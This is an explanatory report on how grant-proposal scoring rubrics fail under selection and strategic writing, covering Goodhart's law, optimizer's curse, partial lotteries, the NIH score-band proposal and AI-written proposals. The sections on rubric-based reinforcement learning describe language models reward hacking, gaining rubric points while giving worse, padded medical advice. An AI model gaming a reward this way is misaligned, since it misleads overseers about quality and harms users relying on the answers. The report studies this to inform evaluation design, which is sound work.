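Papers and citations are the usual measures of success because they are easy to count. Lindner and Nakamura argue that citations alone are not a valid measure of scientific impact. Authors often choose references to persuade readers, and they cite studies with large, clear effects more often than equally relevant studies with small or uncertain ones. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have reported findings that other scientists could not reproduce. A careful project that finds no effect may collect few citations even if it saves other researchers years of work.

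Citations therefore have the same faults as a rubric. They leave out some things a funder may value, such as a useful dataset or a well-trained student, and include others it may not, such as fashion. If reviewers and citing authors both favour fashionable topics, scores will predict citations partly because of that shared bias. The economists' adjustments for applicants' records and institutions would not remove this effect.

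Expert opinion is no more reliable as a standard. Thelwall and colleagues note that in fields with rival schools of thought, a proposal's score may depend on which school the reviewer belongs to. Reviewers also tend to be harsher on work close to their own, which gives an advantage to proposals that no specialist reads. Panels may also depart from the scores for reasons unrelated to an individual proposal's quality, such as to balance different kinds of research.

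Whether a rubric looks valid can depend on the outcome used to judge it. Suppose the funder had paid for both proposals A and B. After five years, B has produced six papers, which is typical of an NIH grant. A's main experiment has failed, but dozens of other groups are using its dataset. The rubric that ranked B first looks valid if the funder counts papers, but not if it measures how much other researchers gained. For a fair test, the funder would have to choose the outcome before seeing the results and base that choice on its definition of merit.

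## What does picking only the top scores do to an imperfect measure?

A correlation describes how closely scores track merit across a whole pool of proposals, but a funder mainly uses the top of the ranking. Proposals get there partly on merit and partly because the score overrates them, so the winners tend to be more overrated than the rest. This happens even if no applicant has seen the rubric.

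### Goodhart's law and its four types

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everyone expects them to get one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording that Strathern popularised.

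Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can fail.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example from a grant competition |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects large errors | Several of the top ten proposals are ordinary ideas that clear prose made look strong. |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal changes at extreme values | Preliminary data usually suggest a feasible project, but the team with the most data has nearly finished the work and hardly needs the grant. |
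| Causal | The funder's own action breaks the link | A funder notices that good projects have detailed timetables and writes one for every applicant, which leaves the projects no better. |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | Applicants learn that a risk plan earns points and paste in a standard one. |

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection. The funder sets a cut-off, and nobody changes their behaviour.

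Every imperfect measure has the regressional problem, so a funder has to allow for it whether or not it counts as a case of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That is fair, since Goodhart described a relationship that collapses under pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that their categories do not match the original discussion.

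### The arithmetic of selection

The noise-free scorer from the earlier example, which computes 0.4 × merit + 0.6 × style, illustrates the regressional effect. Its scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.555 with merit and 0.832 with style.

When a funder takes the top share p of a bell curve, that group's average, in standard deviations above the mean of the pool, is

average of the top share = height of the curve at the cut-off ÷ p

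For the top 10%, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The height of the curve there is 0.1755, and dividing it by 0.10 gives the selected proposals an average score of 1.755. Multiplying that score by each correlation gives an average merit of 0.97 and an average style of 1.46. The table repeats the calculation for other cut-offs.

| Share funded | Average score | Average merit | Average style | Score minus merit | Correlation of score with merit among the funded |
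|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.48 | 2.22 | 1.19 | 0.20 |

Here, tighter selection makes the measure less informative among the selected proposals but still raises their average merit, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign". A funder that wants merit should therefore still prefer the top 10% to the top half.

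Officials who read the score as merit do overestimate the winners more as the cut-off rises. They expect the top 10% to average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean in merit, but the actual figure is 0.97. A funder that studied only its winners might also wrongly conclude that better-written proposals tend to have worse ideas. Merit and style are unrelated among all the proposals, but among the top 10% they have a correlation of −0.68, because a proposal with less merit needed more style to get in.

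When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value tends to fall short of the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average shortfall would be 1.54.

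Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before acting on it, moving less accurate estimates further. In the merit-and-style example, the funder would multiply each standardised score by 0.555. The top 10% would then have an average adjusted score of 0.97, which matches their average merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, calls the regressional type the easiest to beat for this reason.

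This correction is harder for a funder to make, because it requires the score's correlation with merit, which is usually unknown. It changes the ranking only if the scorer is more accurate on some proposals than on others, since otherwise every score shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 in a familiar field and 0.3 in an unfamiliar one, with scores equally spread in both. A score of 1.5 in the familiar field then predicts a merit of 0.9, while a score of 2.0 in the unfamiliar field predicts only 0.6. This adjustment is right for a funder that wants the highest average merit, but it would add to the disadvantage that unusual proposals already face.

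### When the highest scores mean little

Tighter selection can also lower the average merit of the proposals chosen. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and scores merit perfectly, except that a fault adds six standard deviations to the scores of 20 proposals, regardless of their merit. The scores still correlate with merit at 0.77, well above the earlier 0.55. But if the funder can afford only 20 proposals, it will pick those 20, and their average merit will be the same as the whole pool's.

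| Number funded | Average merit |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 0 |

The damage comes from errors that are rare but very large. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. An error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two, and an error of more than eight is about 50 billion times rarer than one of more than four. Under a power law, doubling the size of the error divides its probability by roughly the same factor, perhaps eight, however large the error already is. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. When a score is extremely high, either the merit or the error must be unusual, and if the errors have the heavier tail, the error is the more likely explanation.

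El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed what picking only the top scores does when the measure equals the goal plus an error. Their main results, given below in this report's terms, assume that the error is independent of the goal.

| Distribution of merit | Distribution of error | Average merit as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
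| Even spread between two limits | Exponential (each equal step in size cuts the probability by the same factor) | Rises, then levels off |
| Even spread between two limits | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of the pool |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than merit's | Keeps rising |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If a measure correlates at 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive, and at 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%. This doesn't mean that almost every grant competition is too selective, because errors may not be heavy-tailed. With bell-curve errors, tighter selection raised merit at every cut-off in the earlier table, even though the correlation was only 0.55.

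Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. If errors are independent of merit and have a sufficiently heavier tail than merit does, raising the cut-off far enough brings the average merit of the selected proposals back to that of the pool. If the errors are still independent but have a light enough tail, and merit has no upper limit, that average rises without limit as the cut-off rises.

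Kwa and colleagues mention a bounded score as one way to prevent the worst outcome. Proposal scores are bounded, but this offers little protection if the scorer uses only a small part of the scale. In UKRI's largest call, Gemma's scores were so close together that an error lifting an average proposal to the top mark of 6 would put it more than four standard deviations above the mean.

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption, because a scorer may make larger errors on some kinds of proposal than on others. Suppose half the proposals are strong, with a merit of 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are weak, with a merit of −1, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3, because some are obviously poor and others are fluent enough to get high scores. All errors are normally distributed around zero. Strong proposals then make up 69% of the top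 half by score, 37% of the top 10% and almost none of the top 1%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random if errors vary most where merit is low. The high marks that a language model gave to failed Polish exam answers suggest that a machine can make errors of this kind. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an even worse case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal's value is lowest. Selection then drives that value towards its minimum.

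Extremal failures can also occur without any unusual error, because a relationship that holds for ordinary cases may not hold for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. A scorer trained on past proposals has a similar weakness, since its training data include few unusual proposals. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average but badly wrong where data are sparse. The option with the best prediction falls in that region, and choosing it produces none of the predicted gain.

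### How common are such failures?

The closest evidence comes from reward models, programs that score the answers of AI systems. Kwa and colleagues found that one such model's scores for 16,000 generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that its errors do too, although they did not measure the errors themselves. Yet in earlier experiments, pushing hard for a high reward eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and quality were not independent.

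Gui and colleagues compared reward models' scores with known correct answers. They tested 13 models on five kinds of task, with 32 candidate answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six combinations where they were worse all involved writing code. In one of these, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking one at random.

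So the worst outcomes seem to be uncommon, at least for tasks with checkable answers. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a special measure of the top scores. It is uncertain whether the same holds for grant proposals, because nobody can mark them right or wrong.

The same paper warns about small trials because choosing the best of N candidates depends mostly on how the scorer behaves in the top 1/N of the ranking. A trial with 35 applications, like the one for SAGE, therefore reveals almost nothing about how the scorer would behave in the top 1% of a much larger competition.

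### Three categories at the NIH

Small score differences near a cut-off are weak evidence of a difference in merit, even when selection is benign. With the noise-free scorer, a proposal that scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher than another has more merit only 52% of the time. One response is to stop reporting such differences.

On 14 August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposed replacing reported overall scores with three categories: "most competitive" for the top 25% of applications, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. Panels would still give each discussed application an overall score, but the agency would withhold it and the percentile from applicants, its own programme staff and its advisory councils. These groups would still see the written critiques and the assigned reviewers' marks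 on each criterion.

The NIH proposed the plan partly because the scores have "imperfect discriminative ability" and partly because it wants staff to weigh other factors, such as health priorities and the balance of the portfolio. Cobb (2026), in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*, traces the plan to a November 2025 funding strategy that directed the agency's institutes to stop relying on paylines, the score cut-offs for funding. The agency already uses coarse labels temporarily to clear a backlog. According to UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, panels discuss only 30 to 35% of applications and label the middle third "competitive but not discussed".

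How much merit a funder loses by using a band depends on how staff choose within it. Suppose a funder can fund 10% of proposals and knows only which ones are in the top 25%. In the noise-free example, choosing among these at random gives an average merit of 0.71, compared with 0.97 for following the scores. To make up the difference, the staff's judgement would have to correlate at about 0.3 with merit within the band. Good programme officers may well manage that, particularly if they know what the funder already supports, but the NIH's notice contains no evidence on how well they choose.

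The agency's past data give some support to both sides. Scores only weakly predicted citations among well-scored grants, so small gaps deserve little weight. But the relationship was steepest among the very best scores, and a single band for the top quarter hides those differences.

Critics also object to the secrecy. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) argues that the label "competitive" would cover both an application that narrowly missed funding and one that needs a complete redesign. Early-career researchers use the score to decide whether to resubmit, and universities use it to decide whom to support between grants. Marcum also expects staff to build undocumented rankings from the critiques, which would be less consistent than the scores they replaced. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) urged NIH to keep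 reporting scores. Mondaq points out that officials would gain discretion and that decisions could look more political.

These objections are strong, because the NIH could reduce its staff's reliance on scores without hiding them. It could publish each score with a margin of error and ask officials to explain their choices among proposals whose scores are too close to separate. Withholding the scores makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an official used good judgement or favoured someone. Marcum would instead publish the scores of all applications, funded or not. The comment period closed on 13 October 2026.

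### Lotteries among good proposals

A partial lottery also gives less weight to small differences, but it leaves officials no discretion over who wins. In the usual design, the funder accepts the proposals above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), and many other funders have followed. Supporters say lotteries save panels from long arguments over near-identical proposals, encourage risky research and limit reviewers' favouritism.

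Whether a lottery costs merit depends on the scorer's errors. The table compares two of the earlier examples.

| | Highest scores only | Lottery among twice as many, or five times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Merit and style, funding 10% | 0.97 | 0.78 (drawn from the top 20%) |
| Twenty faulty scores, funding 20 of 1,000 | 0 | 1.48 (drawn from the top 100) |

The lottery loses useful information in the first example, but in the second it protects the competition from a fault at the very top of the scores. Most lotteries would not give a funder that protection, because they accept the highest-scoring proposals automatically.

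The usual design also moves the cut-off problem to the edges of the lottery. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight candidates and two awards. The best candidate wins outright and the next two draw lots for the other award. If the fourth candidate's review score rises by one point, it joins the draw, and its chance of an award jumps from zero to one in three. In real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by one point could shift a candidate's chance by more than 0.3.

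Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + constant, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

The funder chooses the slope, and a program finds the constant that makes the proposals' chances of funding add up to the number of awards. A steep slope works almost like an ordinary ranking, while a flat one works almost like a lottery among all the proposals.

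Suppose A and B, which scored 3.65 and 4.10, compete for one award, and the slope is 1. The constant is −3.375, so B's chance is 72.5% and A's is 27.5%. If A's team hires the editor who raised its total to 4.20, A's chance rises to 55%. Under an ordinary ranking, the same editing would have changed A's result from certain rejection to certain funding. The smooth lottery limits how much style can change the result, but it limits the effect of a real improvement in the project equally.

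Goldberg and colleagues prove that this method loses close to the least possible for a given degree of stability. They measure this loss in review scores, so a funder cannot use the proof to determine how much merit the method would sacrifice.

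## What happens when proposals are written to fit the rubric?

Selecting the highest-scoring proposals overrates the winners even when nobody writes to the rubric. Once applicants know or can guess the criteria, they also change what they write, which is the adversarial type of Goodhart's law. Some of these changes improve the project. For example, a team that adds a risk plan because the funder asks for one may find a real weakness in its design and fix it. Rubric gaming raises the score without changing the project. The funder's choice of weights affects how much of each it gets.

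### How weights direct effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model an applicant who has a fixed number of hours to divide among several activities. Each activity raises one or more marks. The funder sees the marks but not the hours, so it can reward good work only through the marks. In symbols,

mark = f(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

where each x is the time spent on one activity, each a is the rate at which that activity raises this mark, and f rises with effort, either steadily or with diminishing returns.

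Suppose marks rise steadily and a team can spend its time on the study's design or on polishing the text.

| One hour spent on | Method | Clarity | Gain with weights of 50 and 50 | Gain with weights of 70 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Polishing | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With equal weights, polishing the prose raises the score more than improving the design, so a team that only wants the grant will spend its time on the prose. With 70% of the weight on method, improving the design raises the score more, and the switch comes at 60%. Changing the weights reversed the ranking of proposals A and B after they were written, but here it changes which proposal a team writes.

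An activity can also raise the total score the most without being the quickest way to raise any single mark. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a teacher who grades a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one of them. If the two count equally and marks rise at a constant rate, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it adds 2.4 points and studying still adds 2. A rubric that puts most of its weight on one criterion therefore encourages tricks aimed at that criterion.

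Now suppose the scorer mistakes fluency for rigour, so that an hour of polishing also adds 2 points for method. An hour of polishing then earns as many points for method as an hour of design, and more for clarity, so it raises the total score more under any positive weights. If the funder gives clarity no weight, the two activities raise the score equally.

The general result depends on the least time, spent on any mix of activities, that would raise every mark by at least as much as one hour of the desired activity. If that is less than an hour, applicants have no reason to do the desired activity under any rule that rewards higher marks. If it is a full hour, some weighted sum of the marks makes the desired activity a best choice, though it may only tie with others. For instance, if polishing added 2.5 points an hour for method, 48 minutes of it would match an hour of design on method and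 beat it on clarity, so design could not even tie for best choice.

The proof covers weighted products and other formulas as well as sums, so if no set of weights works, a more complex formula won't either. The funder then has to change the marking itself, by using a scorer that can tell rigour from fluency or by asking for evidence that polishing can't produce.

Funders rarely know these rates, and language models have changed them. If a model makes polishing ten times as fast, method needs more than 95% of the weight before an hour on design raises the score more than an hour on polishing. But once the prose earns full marks for clarity, more polishing can't raise that mark, and applicants can spend the remaining hours on the design. Faster polishing could therefore improve proposals, provided it doesn't also raise the mark for method.

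### Training a model against a rubric

The nearest controlled experiments come from rubric-based reinforcement learning, a way of training language models. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. As in a grant competition, the reward depends on the score rather than directly on quality.

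In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. Another language model judged whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three much stronger models checked the results but had no role in the training.

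The experiment separates two failures. In the first, a weak judge misapplies the rubric. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. As training went on, its scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected, counted by weight, rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

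The cases where a judge wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion. This is like giving a team full marks for naming its main risk when the criterion also asked for a response to it. In the second, the judge inferred something the answer never stated. In the third, the judge accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

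A better judge can reduce this first failure. The second occurs when the judge applies the rubric well but the rubric is wrong. To look for it, the researchers had the panel compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

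When the panel rated answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on checking that a statement was true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing all the ways an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should contain.

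This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the balance of criteria. They also trained each version only once, and the panel consisted of language models with biases of their own. Still, all three panel members agreed on the direction of each change.

### More points and worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replicated the reversal in clinical consultation with a newer small model, Qwen3-4B. Its coverage score measured how well answers met detailed rubrics of the kind used in training, while its appropriateness score measured whether they met separate criteria about making the right decision for the patient, which doctors wrote and which were kept out of the training. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters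 and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

Even before any training, an answer could score much higher by dropping the most important advice and mentioning something extra. The researchers edited the model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

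Mahmoud and colleagues blamed criteria missing from the rubrics, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum. Points for easy criteria make up for missing the decision that matters, just as high marks elsewhere lifted the proposal with an unworkable method above proposal A. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing. So the weighted sum causes part of the loss, and missing criteria could well explain some of the rest.

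The damage also depends on the task. Under the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. The paper does not explain the improvement in writing. In science, one judge working without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, while another preferred it in 90%. A research proposal is partly science and partly persuasive writing, so these results don't settle whether training against a funder's rubric would make proposals worse.

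### Remedies and how well they work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested ProRubric, a fuller version of its grouping method. ProRubric rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that the total score could keep rising while scores for conciseness fell, because few criteria covered conciseness. Its method sorted the criteria into broad groups, compared answers on each group separately, and weighted the groups equally, however many criteria each contained.

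| Remedy | Test | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric's grouped criteria | Appropriateness of medical advice | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Dropping about half the criteria at random | Hard medical questions | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Dropping about half the criteria at random | Questions about research | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Equal weight for each group | Medical questions | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Equal weight for each group | Questions about research | 79.6 | 83.2 |
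| Equal weight for each group | General chat | 67.4 | 72.5 |

The three studies used different models and judges, so only the two scores in each row are comparable. All the remedies helped, but appropriateness under ProRubric was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Randomly dropping half the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On questions about research, the score from a stronger judge fell 16.4 points from its peak with this remedy, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training.

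Each remedy would have a drawback for a funder. Giving credit only when a proposal meets every criterion in a group would hurt bold but uneven proposals, including proposal A. Weighting the groups equally would reduce the advantage of the quality with the longest checklist, but the funder might have good reason to care more about some groups than others. Drawing the criteria at random after the deadline would amount to keeping the rubric partly secret.

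### How closely do medical answers resemble proposals?

In both settings, a scorer reads a long answer to an open question and adds up points for meeting written criteria. One training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored 153,600 answers, while a research team may submit only one or two proposals a year. But a team with a language model and a published rubric can score its own drafts as often as it likes before submitting one.

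A funder's rubric may be easier to exploit in one respect, because it is the same for every proposal. Yang and colleagues similarly note that once a model finds an easy way to satisfy a stock criterion such as "well-organized", the same template works on every question. Page limits stop applicants from padding a proposal indefinitely, but the experiment with shorter answers suggests that a limit alone may not help much. Unlike a model in training, applicants also have reasons for restraint, since they will have to do the work they describe and colleagues will read the proposal. The medical experiments are therefore good evidence of how a rubric can go wrong under pressure, but not of how much damage applicants do.

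Research plans are closer to proposals. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes models trained to write such plans, which a copy of the starting model graded. Language models also extracted the research goals and rubrics from documents by experts. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work for the concern that gains under self-grading may not carry over to stronger evaluators.

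Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, identified another weakness in training on research plans, which is that a model can earn points by paraphrasing the question if the question and the criteria come from the same passage of a paper. They took the question from each paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its method and experiments. Leakage of criteria into questions was 3.7%, compared with 11.9 to 34.1% in existing datasets. Models trained on the new data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for models trained on an existing set of science rubrics. A call for proposals can have the same fault. If it says that projects should "engage local partners and address data quality", and the rubric gives points for both, a team can earn them by repeating the phrase.

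### Machine-written proposals in the United States

Real applicants already use language models heavily. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted how often 68 words and phrases that these models tend to overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 27% at the NIH and 54% at UKRI. The length of abstracts and sentences barely changed.

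By 2026 the frequency had fallen well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but was still rising at the NIH. The frequency can fall even if applicants use models just as much, because newer models may overuse these words less and applicants who know about the markers can delete them.

Testing whether machine help improves an applicant's chances requires data on rejected proposals as well as funded ones. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* used confidential records of both from two large universities, covering about 1,600 proposals to the NSF and 4,100 to the NIH. To estimate how much of each abstract a model had written or altered, the researchers compared its vocabulary with that of human abstracts from 2021 and machine rewrites of the same texts. They then compared proposals by the same investigator, so that a tendency of strong applicants to use AI tools would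 not distort the result.

At both the NIH and the NSF, proposals with heavier machine involvement were less distinctive, as was also true of funded grants. At the NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of machine involvement were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. The researchers found no significant link between machine involvement and funding at the NSF, although the smaller number of proposals there makes a modest effect harder to detect.

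Across all NIH grants that started in 2023 and 2024, the same difference in machine involvement was associated with about 5% more papers, but no clear increase in papers among the most-cited 5% of their field. At the NSF, it had no significant association with the number of papers. These figures cover only the first year or two of each project, so important papers may still come.

These results are all associations. Comparing proposals from the same investigator removes lasting differences between people, but the same person may use a model more for a routine project than for an ambitious one. Routine projects might then win funding more often and produce more papers, regardless of who wrote the text. Model-assisted drafts may also fit what NIH reviewers expect, or explain the project better. Only some of these explanations involve gaming. The extra papers are only weak evidence that model-assisted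 winners didn't have worse projects, because researchers who use AI for proposals may also use it to write papers faster.

The reviewers were people, and an automated scorer may respond differently to machine prose. In July 2025 the NIH also limited how much machine writing it accepts, announcing that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be applicants' original work.

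### When good writing becomes cheap

A proposal that fits the rubric closely can be useful evidence of its writer's ability, as long as it takes effort to write. Economists call this a costly signal. If capable people find the effort easier or more worthwhile, they will put in more of it, and the proposal will reflect that. A tool that makes the effort unnecessary removes this evidence, even if it improves the text.

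Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where coders apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They had a language model score more than a million proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the coder had understood the task and tailored the text to it. The model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two readers' scores matched each other, so the model passed the usual check of agreement with people.

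| | Before language models | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut worth as much to a coder as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score, among those hired | 1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Before language models, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance that a hired coder would finish the job with a five-star rating. Effort accounted for much of this association, because coders who spent longer on the job post and proposal tended both to score higher and to do better work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to score lower. The tool's proposals averaged 11.88 points, more than twice the earlier average.

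The scores spread out more as they lost their predictive value. A funder could therefore see this spread and wrongly conclude that its rubric still separates good proposals from bad ones.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the old market without any written signal. Coders in the top fifth by ability got hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures show the simulated effect of losing the signal completely, not a measured effect of AI. Grant proposals should also lose less information, because they contain a research design that reviewers can examine directly, whereas the coders spent only about a minute and a half on each application.

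When proposals take less effort to write, people can also apply more often. The freelance employers considered about 17 applications per job after language models arrived, up from 12, but a smaller share of those they received. Applications for the ERC's early-career grants have risen as the budget has shrunk. According to ERR News, the planned budget would pay for about 373 grants, or one for every 21 applications, compared with roughly one in 11 in the previous call.

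Mari Moora of the University of Tartu, the former panel member who blamed AI for much of the increase, also says that average scientific quality has not risen with the number of proposals. This claim is an impression rather than a measurement, because Moora recognised machine-written proposals partly by their dull ideas. Some proposals also cited sources that do not exist, and Moora suggests checking references before any full review.

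The head of the Estonian Research Council says funders are discussing whether to have AI rank applications and leave the bottom third without expert review. This would make fitting the rubric more valuable, because a good project might never reach an expert if its proposal fits the rubric poorly.

### Uneven polish

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyse a market in which people differ both in the quality an observer wants to measure and in how easily they can game the measure. As the stakes rise, the measure reveals more about gaming ability and less about quality. Showing it to more observers can also make it less informative for existing ones. If a second funder adopted the same automated score, applicants would have more to gain from raising it, so the score could become less informative for the first funder.

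With the noise-free scorer from earlier, which computes 0.4 × merit + 0.6 × style, added polish changes the correlation between score and merit only if some applicants gain more of it than others. If everyone gains the same amount, every score rises equally and the correlation stays at 0.55.

If a random half of the applicants gain two standard deviations of style and the rest gain nothing, the variance of style rises from 1 to 2. The score's variance becomes 0.16 + 0.36 × 2 = 0.88, and its correlation with merit falls to 0.4 ÷ √0.88, or about 0.43. If all applicants instead reach the same level of style, the ranking depends only on merit.

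| Who gains polish | Correlation of score with merit |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or everyone equally | 0.55 |
| A random half, by two standard deviations | 0.43 |
| The half with more merit, by two standard deviations | 0.78 |
| The half with less merit, by two standard deviations | −0.11 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the same style | 0.80 |
| Everyone reaches the same style | 1.00 |

When a random half of applicants polish their proposals to fit the rubric, the loss of merit is smaller than the unfairness. If the funder supports the top 10% of proposals, the winners' average merit falls from 0.97 to 0.81 standard deviations above the mean. But the applicants who polished their proposals win about 97% of the awards, and each of the others has a 0.6% chance of winning, down from 10%.

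The effect is worst when half the applicants have the advantage. If a tenth or nine tenths have it, the correlation is about 0.50. Use of language models in US proposals is uneven in roughly this way. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* found two clusters of abstracts, one with almost no machine writing and another with 10 to 15% of sentences altered. Naser found that in Britain the marker words increased most at Innovate UK, which funds business innovation, and at the biotechnology research council, and least at the arts and environment councils. A broad competition could therefore favour the fields that adopted the tools first, though that advantage should shrink if the others catch up.

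*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI cover letter tool on Freelancer.com and found that letters improved most among people who had previously written poorly. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest gains among weaker applicants, but these did not lead to more interviews because they were mostly in standard parts of the letter. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode with the researcher Bo Cowgill, the general point is that AI can blur or sharpen signals, depending on whether the more skilled or the less skilled gain most from it.

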